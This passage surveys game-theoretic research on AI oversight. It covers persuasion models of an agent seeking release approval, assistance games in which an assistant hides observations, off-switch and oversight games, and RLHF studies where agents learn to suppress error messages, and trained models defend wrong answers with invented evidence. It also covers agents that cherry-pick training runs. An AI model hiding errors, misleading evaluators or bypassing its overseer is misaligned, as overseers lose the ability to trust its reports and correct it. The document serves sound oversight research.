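In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

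| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 70 |

Out of 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. The judge understands all this but gets no more verdicts right than with no investigation.

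The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to the prior belief. Here, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that every set of beliefs with the right average can come from some experiment. If the receiver acts at a belief of *t* or more and starts at a lower belief *p*, the sender can obtain the action with probability *p*/*t*, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

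In the release example, the supervisor should approve a release when at least 75% confident that it is sound. At the usual starting point of 80%, the supervisor would approve without any tests, so an agent that wants approval gains nothing from running one. If only 60% of releases were sound, the agent's best test would pass every sound release and half of the flawed ones. The supervisor would then approve 80 releases in 100, including 20 flawed ones, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 0, which is no better than never shipping.

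The supervisor can do better by committing to a stricter standard. If the agent knows that approval requires 95% confidence, its best test lets through only about 3 flawed releases for every 60 sound ones, and the supervisor's average payoff rises to about 51. But the supervisor must be willing to refuse a release at 90% confidence, even though shipping it would be worthwhile. The supervisor also has to know the test's error rates, because overrating a weak test can leave the supervisor worse off than having no test.

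### How much the receiver can still gain

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies this model to an AI that sees the truth and chooses what to reveal. The human guesses the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions, such as whether each module of a release works. The human earns 1 point for each correct guess, and the AI earns 1 point for each "yes" guess, correct or not.

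Let *R*₀ be what the human expects to earn using only prior beliefs. When the AI reveals information in the way that is best for itself, the human's expected earnings *R* satisfy

*R*₀ ≤ *R* ≤ (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

The lower limit follows from Good's theorem. Yachbes and Tardos prove the upper limit, which means that the AI's information can close at most half the gap between the human's accuracy and perfect accuracy. Since *R*₀ is at least *n*/2, the human can never earn more than 1.5 times *R*₀. The upper limit doesn't guarantee any benefit.

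The proof adds together what the AI and the human earn. A fact whose true answer is "yes" can earn them at most 2 in total, and one whose answer is "no" at most 1, so the more the AI is sure to earn, the lower the limit on what the human can earn. The AI can always secure a fair amount by naming two possible states of the world, one true and one drawn at random from the prior. If a fact's answer is "yes" in either state, a human who guesses "yes" has at least a 50% chance of being right.

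If the facts are independent, the human gains nothing. The prosecutor example has only one fact, so the judge stays at 70 correct verdicts in 100. When facts are related, the AI may have to reveal some of them to create doubt about others. In one example with six facts, the human's expected earnings rise from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of 1.26. The largest possible factor is between 1.26 and 1.5, but nobody has found its exact value.

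### Competing advisers

One response is to consult several advisers with different aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI models made by drug companies. Each model's payoff is higher when patients recover, but also when the doctor prescribes its company's drugs. These biases can cancel out, so that the models' average payoff matches the doctor's.

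Collina and colleagues' general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, apart from a constant, stays within *ε* of the user's payoff in every situation. They prove that the user then loses at most 2*ε* compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. This holds in any equilibrium, that is, whenever no adviser can gain by changing only its own approach. One version of the result requires that a helpful adviser could lead the user to the best action. In another, the user evaluates all the advisers and then picks one.

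To see why it works, suppose the user is doing badly. Any adviser could switch to being as helpful as possible, but in equilibrium none would gain from doing so. The weighted average of their payoffs would therefore not rise. But that average closely follows the user's payoff, which would rise, so the user can't have been doing very badly.

The condition seems attainable in some settings. Collina and colleagues created 100 AI raters by varying a prompt and compared them with a target set of ratings. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single rater on ethical judgements and 75% less on films. A simple average was worse than the best single rater on films, so a user can't rely on simply averaging the advice. The researchers calculated the weights from the target ratings, which a real user wouldn't have, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist.

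It requires the user to know how each adviser behaves and to respond in the best way. It also fails if all the advisers share a bias. If every agent reviewing a release gains from approval and none loses when a flawed version ships, no weighting of their payoffs will produce the supervisor's. Agents may also cooperate instead of competing, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

### Comparing the remedies

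Gunsilius and colleagues directly compared several remedies in their experiments. In some of the simulated trials, the programme raised employment by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points. The table shows how often each method produced a significant result.

| Method | No effect | 6.2-point effect | 9.6-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna's own p-value | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plan fixed in advance | 5% by design | 78.8% | 99.0% |
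| GPT-6-Luna's analysis on new data | 4.1–5.9% | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Correction from repeated runs | 2.0% | 49.5% | 87.9% |

Fixing the plan in advance worked best, but the plan tested employment, the outcome where the researchers had put the effect. A plan that named the wrong outcome could have missed it. The plan also has to include the rule for drawing a conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), only 11 of one agent's 20 plans had an explicit rule. When the instructions told that agent to look for support for a hypothesis, its estimates barely changed but its conclusions did. A complete plan can still be slanted, like the prosecutor's investigation, which is also fixed in advance.

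Keeping a log of every run lets a reader see how many attempts came before the reported one. In InnovationEval, a test described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluators removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the improvement remained. But a log only helps if somebody reads it, and it can't show experiments that the agent avoided. It also can't correct for selection in the agent's sources. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that AI scientists that rely on published papers will see too many positive results, because failed experiments are published less often.

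Holding back data lets the agent explore freely and still be tested fairly. But the new dataset in the table was as large as the original, and an agent that has to split one dataset will find fewer real effects. The method also works only if the agent can't see the held-back data, and the data become less reliable as a test each time someone uses them to choose between versions. They should also resemble the conditions in which people will use the result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents' gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. Runs that had broken the rules were also overrepresented among the highest scorers, so a reviewer should check for violations before ranking the results.

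Having someone else choose the experiment is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses the prosecutor's advantage. A judge who could choose the investigation would pick the one that always reveals the truth. But an outsider may know less than the agent about where a release is likely to fail, or may have other aims. The agent may also still influence the choice if it supplies the list of possible tests. If it learns early which tests were chosen, it can prepare for those alone. In the release example, the supervisor could let the agent test as much as it liked, require it to submit a final version, and only then choose the tests that decide whether to ship.

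## Finding when an agent gains by limiting the overseer's view

A prosecutor who wants convictions gains by leaving the judge in doubt, because the two want different things. But an agent that wants exactly what its overseer wants can also have a reason to hide something. So if a reviewer finds that an agent removed lines from a log, that alone doesn't show whose interests the agent was serving.

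### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a human and an AI share one payoff that only the human knows at the start. The AI does best by learning what the human prefers and acting on it. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), two groups of researchers introduced the model independently, in 2014 and 2016.

Early analyses assumed that both sides see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, drops this assumption. At each step, both sides receive the payoff

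*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ; *θ*),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴬ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and *θ* stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows *θ*. Each side also makes its own observations. A pair of policies, one for each side, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total payoff. Because the payoff is shared, anything the assistant hides under an optimal pair is hidden for the human's benefit.

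Often the assistant does best by revealing its own failures. Suppose it must install software on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and earns 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The assistant shares that gain, so it switches logging on even though the log may show that it failed.

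### Interference by an action and by a policy

Observation interference means choosing an action that leaves the human less informed, in Blackwell's sense, than another action with the same effects and reward.

This definition judges each action separately and ignores the assistant's reasons for choosing it. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, another rule for choosing actions would have the same effects and reward but leave a human who knows the rule better informed. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked could try the handle in front of the human, which would show her this and change nothing else. A policy of leaving the handle alone interferes in this second sense.

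Neither definition accounts for what the human already knows. An assistant that hides an operating system's version number counts as interfering even if the human saw the number a minute earlier and it can't have changed. This doesn't affect the theorems, but a reviewer who applied the definitions mechanically to a log would flag some harmless omissions.

### Passing on what only the assistant knows

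In the main example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can't message the human and can only remove versions from the list. Installing a version that is available and works earns 1, and anything else earns 0.

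Suppose six versions are available and two of them work. A human who sees all six has a one in three chance of picking one that works. If the assistant removes the four that don't, she always succeeds. Removing a version is interference at the level of the action, because the full list contains more information about what is available. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game requires it. The human can install any version left on the list without having to decode anything.

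Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs such actions under either of two conditions:

- The assistant has no private information, meaning that its observations follow from the human's.
- The assistant can send the human unlimited messages at no cost.

In each case, at least one optimal pair involves no interfering actions. With messages, the assistant could show all six versions and say which two work. The researchers still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. That is a good reason to shorten a log of 10,000 lines but a weak one to delete entries from a list of six, where a note beside each entry would give the same information.

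### Why information still does not hurt

This example is consistent with Good's theorem, even though the human does better with the shorter list. To a human who knows the assistant's policy, the shorter list shows which versions are both available and compatible, while the full list shows only which are available. Nobody could produce either list from the other without knowing more about the machine, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank either as more informative.

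Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere. The proof starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant does interfere, and replaces its policy with a more informative one. The human can then recreate her old view by mentally adding noise or dropping detail, and act as she did before. The payoff is unchanged, so the new pair is also optimal. This extends Good's theorem from one decision maker to two who share a payoff.

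The result can fail when someone else wants the human to lose. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe a defender and an attacker who each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1. If they search the same place, each gets half, even if the treasure isn't there. With no information, the defender expects 1/2. An AI that tells only the defender where the treasure is raises this to 3/4, but if it tells both, the defender is back at 1/2. In another of their games, publishing part of the truth helps the defender, but publishing all of it does not. A full public record can therefore be worse than a partial one if attackers also read it.

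### Altering a choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere because it needs information that the human has. In the second example, a human picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and must later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

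Today both machines are CPU machines, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant can alter the display so that one appears to be a GPU machine. The right machine is worth 1 today and 10 later. If the assistant initially considers each preference equally likely, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| What the assistant displays | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
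| The true choice | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A false choice between GPU and CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The false display loses half a point today because the human can no longer see which machine has the processor she likes, but it gains 5 points later because the assistant no longer has to guess.

The theorem about policies still holds here, but only because the human could see the true display and pick the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. That would also earn 10.5, but nobody would choose this way without agreeing on a code first. If she picks the machine she likes best, the assistant has to interfere to reach 10.5. It would still have to interfere if it could send her messages, because she has the missing information, but not if they could both send messages.

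The assistant could ask the human instead. Emmons and colleagues answer that asking before every decision would be tiresome if there were many. But in this example, one question about GPUs would settle the matter without showing the human a machine that doesn't exist.

### Giving a summary instead of the manual

The third reason to interfere is that people make mistakes. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × its expected payoff). At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she becomes almost certain to choose the best action. If the expected payoffs of two options differ by *d*, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)).

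In the example, a command has two possible settings. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so a human who reads it expects the better setting to be worth 4. At *β* = 1, the expected payoffs are

manual: ½ × 7/(1 + e⁻⁷) + ½ × 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 3.86,

summary: 4/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 3.93.

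The assistant should therefore provide the summary, and doing so counts as interference under both definitions. Neither side has private information, so better communication wouldn't remove the assistant's reason to interfere. Good's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a decision maker who always takes the best action after seeing the information.

The summary helps in this example by concealing how little is sometimes at stake. A human who learns from the manual that the settings differ by only 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time, compared with 2% for a human who has read the summary. Emmons and colleagues instead say that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length or difficulty. If long manuals also confuse people, that would be a further reason to summarise them.

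The advantage also depends on how reliable the human is.

| *β* | Chance of picking the better setting when they differ by 1 | Payoff with manual | Payoff with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The most error-prone humans do better with the manual, because learning that a setting is worth 7 makes them much more likely to choose it. The researchers prove that extra information never hurts when *β* is small enough. When *β* is large enough, information hurts if it shows only how much better the best option is. So even within this model, a developer shouldn't assume that the users who make the most mistakes need the least information.

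### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding a product from a human gives her one kind of information and takes away another. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first quality of each product. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide any product from the human, who then chooses among the rest by their first quality.

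The experiment consisted of 30,000 trials. When the assistant knew the second quality of two products and the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. When the human chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. An assistant with no private information only did harm by hiding products. The more an assistant knew, the more it gained from hiding them.

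We can calculate the average payoff exactly in the extreme cases. A "reliable" human here always picks the visible product that scores highest on the first quality.

| Products hidden | Reliable human, assistant knows nothing | Reliable human, assistant knows all five | Random human, assistant knows all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
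| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could instead tell a reliable human its five numbers, she would average 1.48, more than she would with any amount of hiding. The simulation involved no real people, so it shows how the trade-off works but not how much a deployed assistant should hide.

### When training rewards hidden errors

Developers can't give an assistant the human's true payoff directly, so they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. People compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and training steers the assistant towards outputs that this model rates highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the assistant did. Training then maximises how good the assistant's work looks to them, which can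 differ from how good it is.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, and the human reads the log. The driver alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 11. If CUDA fails to install and the log shows the error, the result is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A hidden failure is worth −4 − *r*, where *r* is how much the human dislikes the concealment.

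Suppose the human sees a log that mentions only the driver, and suspects a hidden failure with probability *p*. To her, the result looks worth

*p*(−4 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*(5 + *r*).

A hidden failure looks better than a visible one if this is more than −4, which happens when *p* < 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so a human who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure will still prefer that log to one that shows the error. The next table assumes that *r* = 1, the installation works half the time, and *p* = 0.5.

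| What the agent does | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Installs only the driver | −2 | 1 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 4.5 | 3 |

Training therefore produces an agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent makes its work look better by increasing how much the human overestimates it.

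A more suspicious human can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and *p* is 0.9. The agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but the log makes this look worth −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth only −2.5 but also looks worth −2.5, so training favours an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when the agent accepts a worse result so that the human underestimates it less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

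If what the human sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise, then any policy from RLHF that is worse than the best one provably has at least one of these faults. The human's average overestimate minus her average underestimate equals how good the policy looks minus how good it is. The trained policy looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

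### Evidence from trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

After the models were trained, evaluators approved a share of programs that was 14.3 percentage points higher, although the programs were correct barely more often. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. In one version of the question task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

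The programming result closely resembles the log example. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. It learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. The evaluators could see all of the code but didn't have time to check it thoroughly. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but current agents often produce far more work than anyone can check in ten minutes.

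In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in simulated shopping. Their assistant could see product details that the customer couldn't. When a simulated customer rated each conversation as soon as it ended, training steadily raised satisfaction while the customer's true benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had a resolution that neither had.

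### Proposed repairs

Liang and colleagues fix this by collecting feedback later. A separate model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs, and the customer rates the conversation only after learning the outcome. A false claim may still cause a bad purchase, but it can't make the purchase look good afterwards. This training raised both satisfaction and true benefit, and participants in an online study also did better. The method works only if the simulation exposes the problem. That was easy here because the researchers had a table of every product's true features, but a simulated launch of new software won't reveal a flaw that nobody has described.

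Lang and colleagues propose instead that the learning system account for what the human could see. With an accurate model of what the human believes when she reads each log, the system can interpret her feedback correctly. They tested this in four simple cases where ordinary training failed, and the system found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck.

The method fails here because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The human's feedback therefore can't show how she values the two cases separately, and more feedback of the same kind wouldn't help.

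The method also requires someone to specify the human's beliefs about everything the agent may have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider this unrealistic and suggest modelling beliefs about a few important features instead. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system with a model of this belief would learn from their approval that they liked grasping. Lang and Forré work out when such feedback is enough to recover the human's values, and suggest using large AI models to represent the beliefs. Their work is theoretical, so it is still unclear how well an AI model can represent an evaluator's mistakes.

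### If the human does not know the agent's policy

The reassuring results about assistance games assume that the human knows the assistant's policy. Her beliefs can then stay calibrated even when the assistant interferes, so that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. She may be less certain than she could have been, but the assistant doesn't give her false beliefs. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception.

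The same assumption would also stop an agent from gaining by hiding errors under RLHF. Lang and colleagues prove that if the human knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly, the agent's work looks, on average, exactly as good as it is. In the table above, a human who knew that the agent hid every error would treat a log with only the driver as proof of failure. The human would then value hiding errors at 3, its true value, and training would favour showing them. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and overseers of AI agents will rarely meet them.

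A weaker condition is enough for calibrated beliefs, namely that the human starts with calibrated probabilities for the policies the agent might have. In the release example, suppose every agent knows whether its release is flawed, but half of the agents report every flaw and the other half report none. A supervisor who receives no warning should be 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, confident that the release is sound. That is correct on average across all the agents, but releases from the agents that never report flaws are sound only 80% of the time. A supervisor who assumed that every agent reports flaws would be certain that any release without a warning was sound, and would be wrong about one in five releases from the agents that never report. The supervisor's experience may also stop being a good guide when a company updates the model.

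*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what an assistant should infer from a human's action depends on her whole policy. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles this by training an assistant with a fixed model of the human, which can be wrong about real users. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead studies a human and an assistant who learn to coordinate over many rounds. The human also needs a reason to trust the assistant's signals. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI's request for oversight changes the human's beliefs only if it is a credible signal.

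Some of the benefits of interference don't depend on the human knowing the agent's policy. Someone who thinks the shortened list of CUDA versions is complete will still install one that works. But she may conclude that the missing versions are unavailable and tell a colleague so, and a model that ends with the installation doesn't include that mistake. Overseers often use one log for several purposes, and an agent that shortens it for one purpose may not know about the others.

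A reviewer can test an agent's reasons for hiding something by giving it an easy way to explain itself. In the CUDA example, this could be a space for comments beside each version. An assistant that hid versions only to pass on what it knew would lose nothing by showing the full list with comments. If it keeps hiding them, the reviewer should check whether it is trying to learn a preference or prevent a mistake, or whether its training rewarded it for looking good. Continued hiding doesn't prove bad intent, because hiding may lead to the same shared payoff as commenting, and the assistant may have learned hiding first.

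## Deciding what the overseer sees and who has the last word

An overseer can't defeat hidden information by looking at everything, because nobody has time to read every tool call of a busy agent. The overseer therefore faces the same calculation as the agent. An observation is worth having if it can change an intervention, such as approving, correcting or stopping the agent, by enough to repay the attention it takes:

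net worth = (chance that it changes the intervention) × (average gain when it does) − attention.

### What an observation is worth to the overseer

Suppose half of the "ready to ship" reports in the release example come from agents that read the audit and found nothing wrong, and half from agents that never opened it. The supervisor can read the audit too, which takes attention worth 20. Reading it is worth 40 if the agent skipped it and nothing if the agent has already acted on it. A supervisor who can't tell these cases apart gains 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0 on average by reading every audit. With a list of the sources each agent skipped, the supervisor reads only the audits that agents didn't open and gains an average of 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 10 per release, less the few seconds it takes to read the list.

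The list has this value only if the supervisor can open the audit. A release with an unread audit is still 80% likely to be sound, above the 75% needed to ship. A supervisor who could only approve or refuse would approve it anyway, and the list would make no difference.

| Feed | What the supervisor might do differently | When it is worth little |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, shown live | Stop a harmful step | Such steps are rare, or the supervisor can't stop them in time |
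| Sources consulted | Doubt a conclusion that depends on a weak source | The supervisor can't judge the sources |
| Sources skipped | Open them, or send the agent back | They couldn't have changed the decision |
| Final report | Approve, refuse or ask a question | It reads the same for sound and flawed releases |

A supervisor reading a list of the agent's sources can only notice a skipped audit if they know the audit exists. Software can flag the omission by comparing the files the agent opened with those in its search results, or with a list of required checks.

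Live viewing takes the most attention. The test on customers' accounts left the agent and the customers 145 worse off in total. If one run in 50 includes such a test, stopping it saves an average of 2.9 per run. Watching every run is therefore not worthwhile if it takes attention worth 5 per run. But software could pause the agent whenever it is about to touch a live account and call the supervisor. That would take attention worth 0.1 per run and prevent almost as much loss as watching every run.

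People can also divide their attention within a single case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, has an AI judge them, and asks for human opinions on the aspects where they should help most. On 3,408 conference submissions, human opinions on three aspects gave nearly the same accuracy as opinions on all ten (mean absolute error differed by 0.013). The test was retrospective, so it doesn't show how reviewers would behave if asked for only three opinions.

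Some overseers are AI models, and they may divide their attention badly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by another AI model and could look up the facts behind each line. It caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. When it chose how many lines to check, it nearly always checked none or all of them, and it switched near the point where the two options were equally good. It therefore used partial checks too rarely, although this hurt its results only slightly on this task. It corrected every wrong figure its lookups exposed, so the errors it missed were in lines it hadn't checked.

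### The off-switch game

Seeing a problem helps only if the overseer gets a chance to act on it, and sometimes the agent decides whether that happens. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) builds on a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the original off-switch game, an AI can take an action, switch itself off, or defer by waiting for a human to choose between the two. The action has the same payoff *u* for both the AI and the human, but only the human knows *u*. Switching off has a payoff of 0.

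Suppose that the action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 1. If the AI waits, the human allows the action only when it is good, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 6 = 3. In general, waiting is at least as good as either alternative because

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

This is the inequality behind Good's theorem, with the human's decision in place of the evidence. The AI has a reason to defer as long as it is unsure whether the human would want the action, but it gains nothing by waiting if it is certain the action is good. The result also requires that waiting not reduce the payoff. If waiting lowered the payoff in the example by 2.5, the AI would do better to act alone.

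### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows, which is rarely true of someone supervising an agent that has just read a thousand files. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the shared payoff, and look for the optimal pair of policies.

In their file deletion game, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has deletion code that suits only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

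| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The human then knows any request concerns modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The AI bypasses a rational human whose goals it shares because waiting is its only way to tell her which code it has, and she would learn nothing if it always waited.

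She loses something by this arrangement because, on version 2.0, the AI runs legacy code that she would have stopped. If the AI could tell her which code it had, it could wait every time, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

If the human knows everything the AI knows, there is a best pair of policies in which the AI always defers. If the AI knows everything the human knows, there is one in which it never defers. Both results hold even if neither side knows the full state of the world. They also apply if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, because the listener then knows everything the speaker knows. In this model, giving the human the last word loses nothing as long as the AI can pass on all it knows.

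### How more information can reduce deference

Making the human better informed does not always make the AI defer more. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the game, in which the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the AI has code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
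| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait. If she sees the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking and wait only when it has code B. It then waits half as often, even though she knows more. The next table adds two arrangements for comparison.

| What the human knows | What the AI does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
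| First digit | Always waits | 1 |
| Full version number | Always waits | 7/6 |
| Full version number | Waits only with code B | 4/3 |
| Full version number and code type | Always waits | 5/3 |

The full version number lets the human treat versions 1.0 and 1.1 differently, but that is most useful if she also knows which code she is judging. The AI tells her by asking only about code B. A designer who values deference for its own sake could require the AI to keep waiting, which would give up 1/6 of the payoff. Letting the AI name the code would be better still.

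Withholding information from the AI can backfire too. In another example, an assistant decides whether to try to fix a programmer's code, and only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should defer unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should defer only when there are few. It then defers in one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

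Limited messages can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that makes one of three observations, two of them rare and one common. They argue that the AI should always defer if it can't send messages, but should defer only after the rare observations if it can choose between two messages. With their exact payoffs, however, an AI with two messages could do equally well by always deferring and sending the same message for the common observation and one of the rare ones. A small change to the payoffs for the common observation removes this tie. With that change and a 5% chance of each rare observation, the results are as follows.

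| Messages the AI can choose from | How often it defers | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.5 |
| Two | 10% | 9.75 |
| Three | 100% | 10.75 |

When the AI has two messages available, it uses them to tell the human which rare observation it has made, and it handles the common case itself. With a third message, it can report the common case too, so it can go back to deferring every time. A designer who gives an agent a short list of reasons for asking should therefore check that the list covers the ordinary cases.

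In all these examples, better information or more messages raised the joint payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that neither can lower it when both sides follow the best pair of policies. But the payoff can fall if the human ignores the fact that the AI chose to ask. Suppose an agent has filtered out the bad releases in a risky category and asks only about the good ones. A supervisor who learns the category but overlooks the filtering may refuse them all, and would have done better without knowing the category.

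The results assume that both sides play as well as possible in a single round, that human feedback is free, and that the payoff captures everything both sides care about. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples are still a good reason to measure how often an agent defers after a change in what its overseer sees, instead of assuming that it defers more when the overseer sees more.

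### Choosing when to ask and when to oversee

Real overseers decide many times whether to pay attention. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, models these repeated decisions. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action. The AI's control layer chooses to play (go ahead) or to ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or to oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
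|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can't override the AI if it plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where people can't realistically force an intervention, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

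Their main guarantee is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human can't lose by the switch. It requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which the long-run values to the AI and the human can be written as

*V*ᴬ = Φ(*π*ᴬ, *π*ᴴ) + *U*ᴬ(*π*ᴴ) and *V*ᴴ = Φ(*π*ᴬ, *π*ᴴ) + *U*ᴴ(*π*ᴬ).

Here *π*ᴬ and *π*ᴴ are their policies, and Φ is a part of the value that they share. When the AI changes its own policy, *U*ᴬ stays the same, so any gain to the AI must come from Φ, and the human receives that gain too. The human could still lose through *U*ᴴ, so the second condition requires that *U*ᴴ never fall when the AI asks less. This condition would fail, for example, if the human learned something useful from each request and Φ didn't include that benefit.

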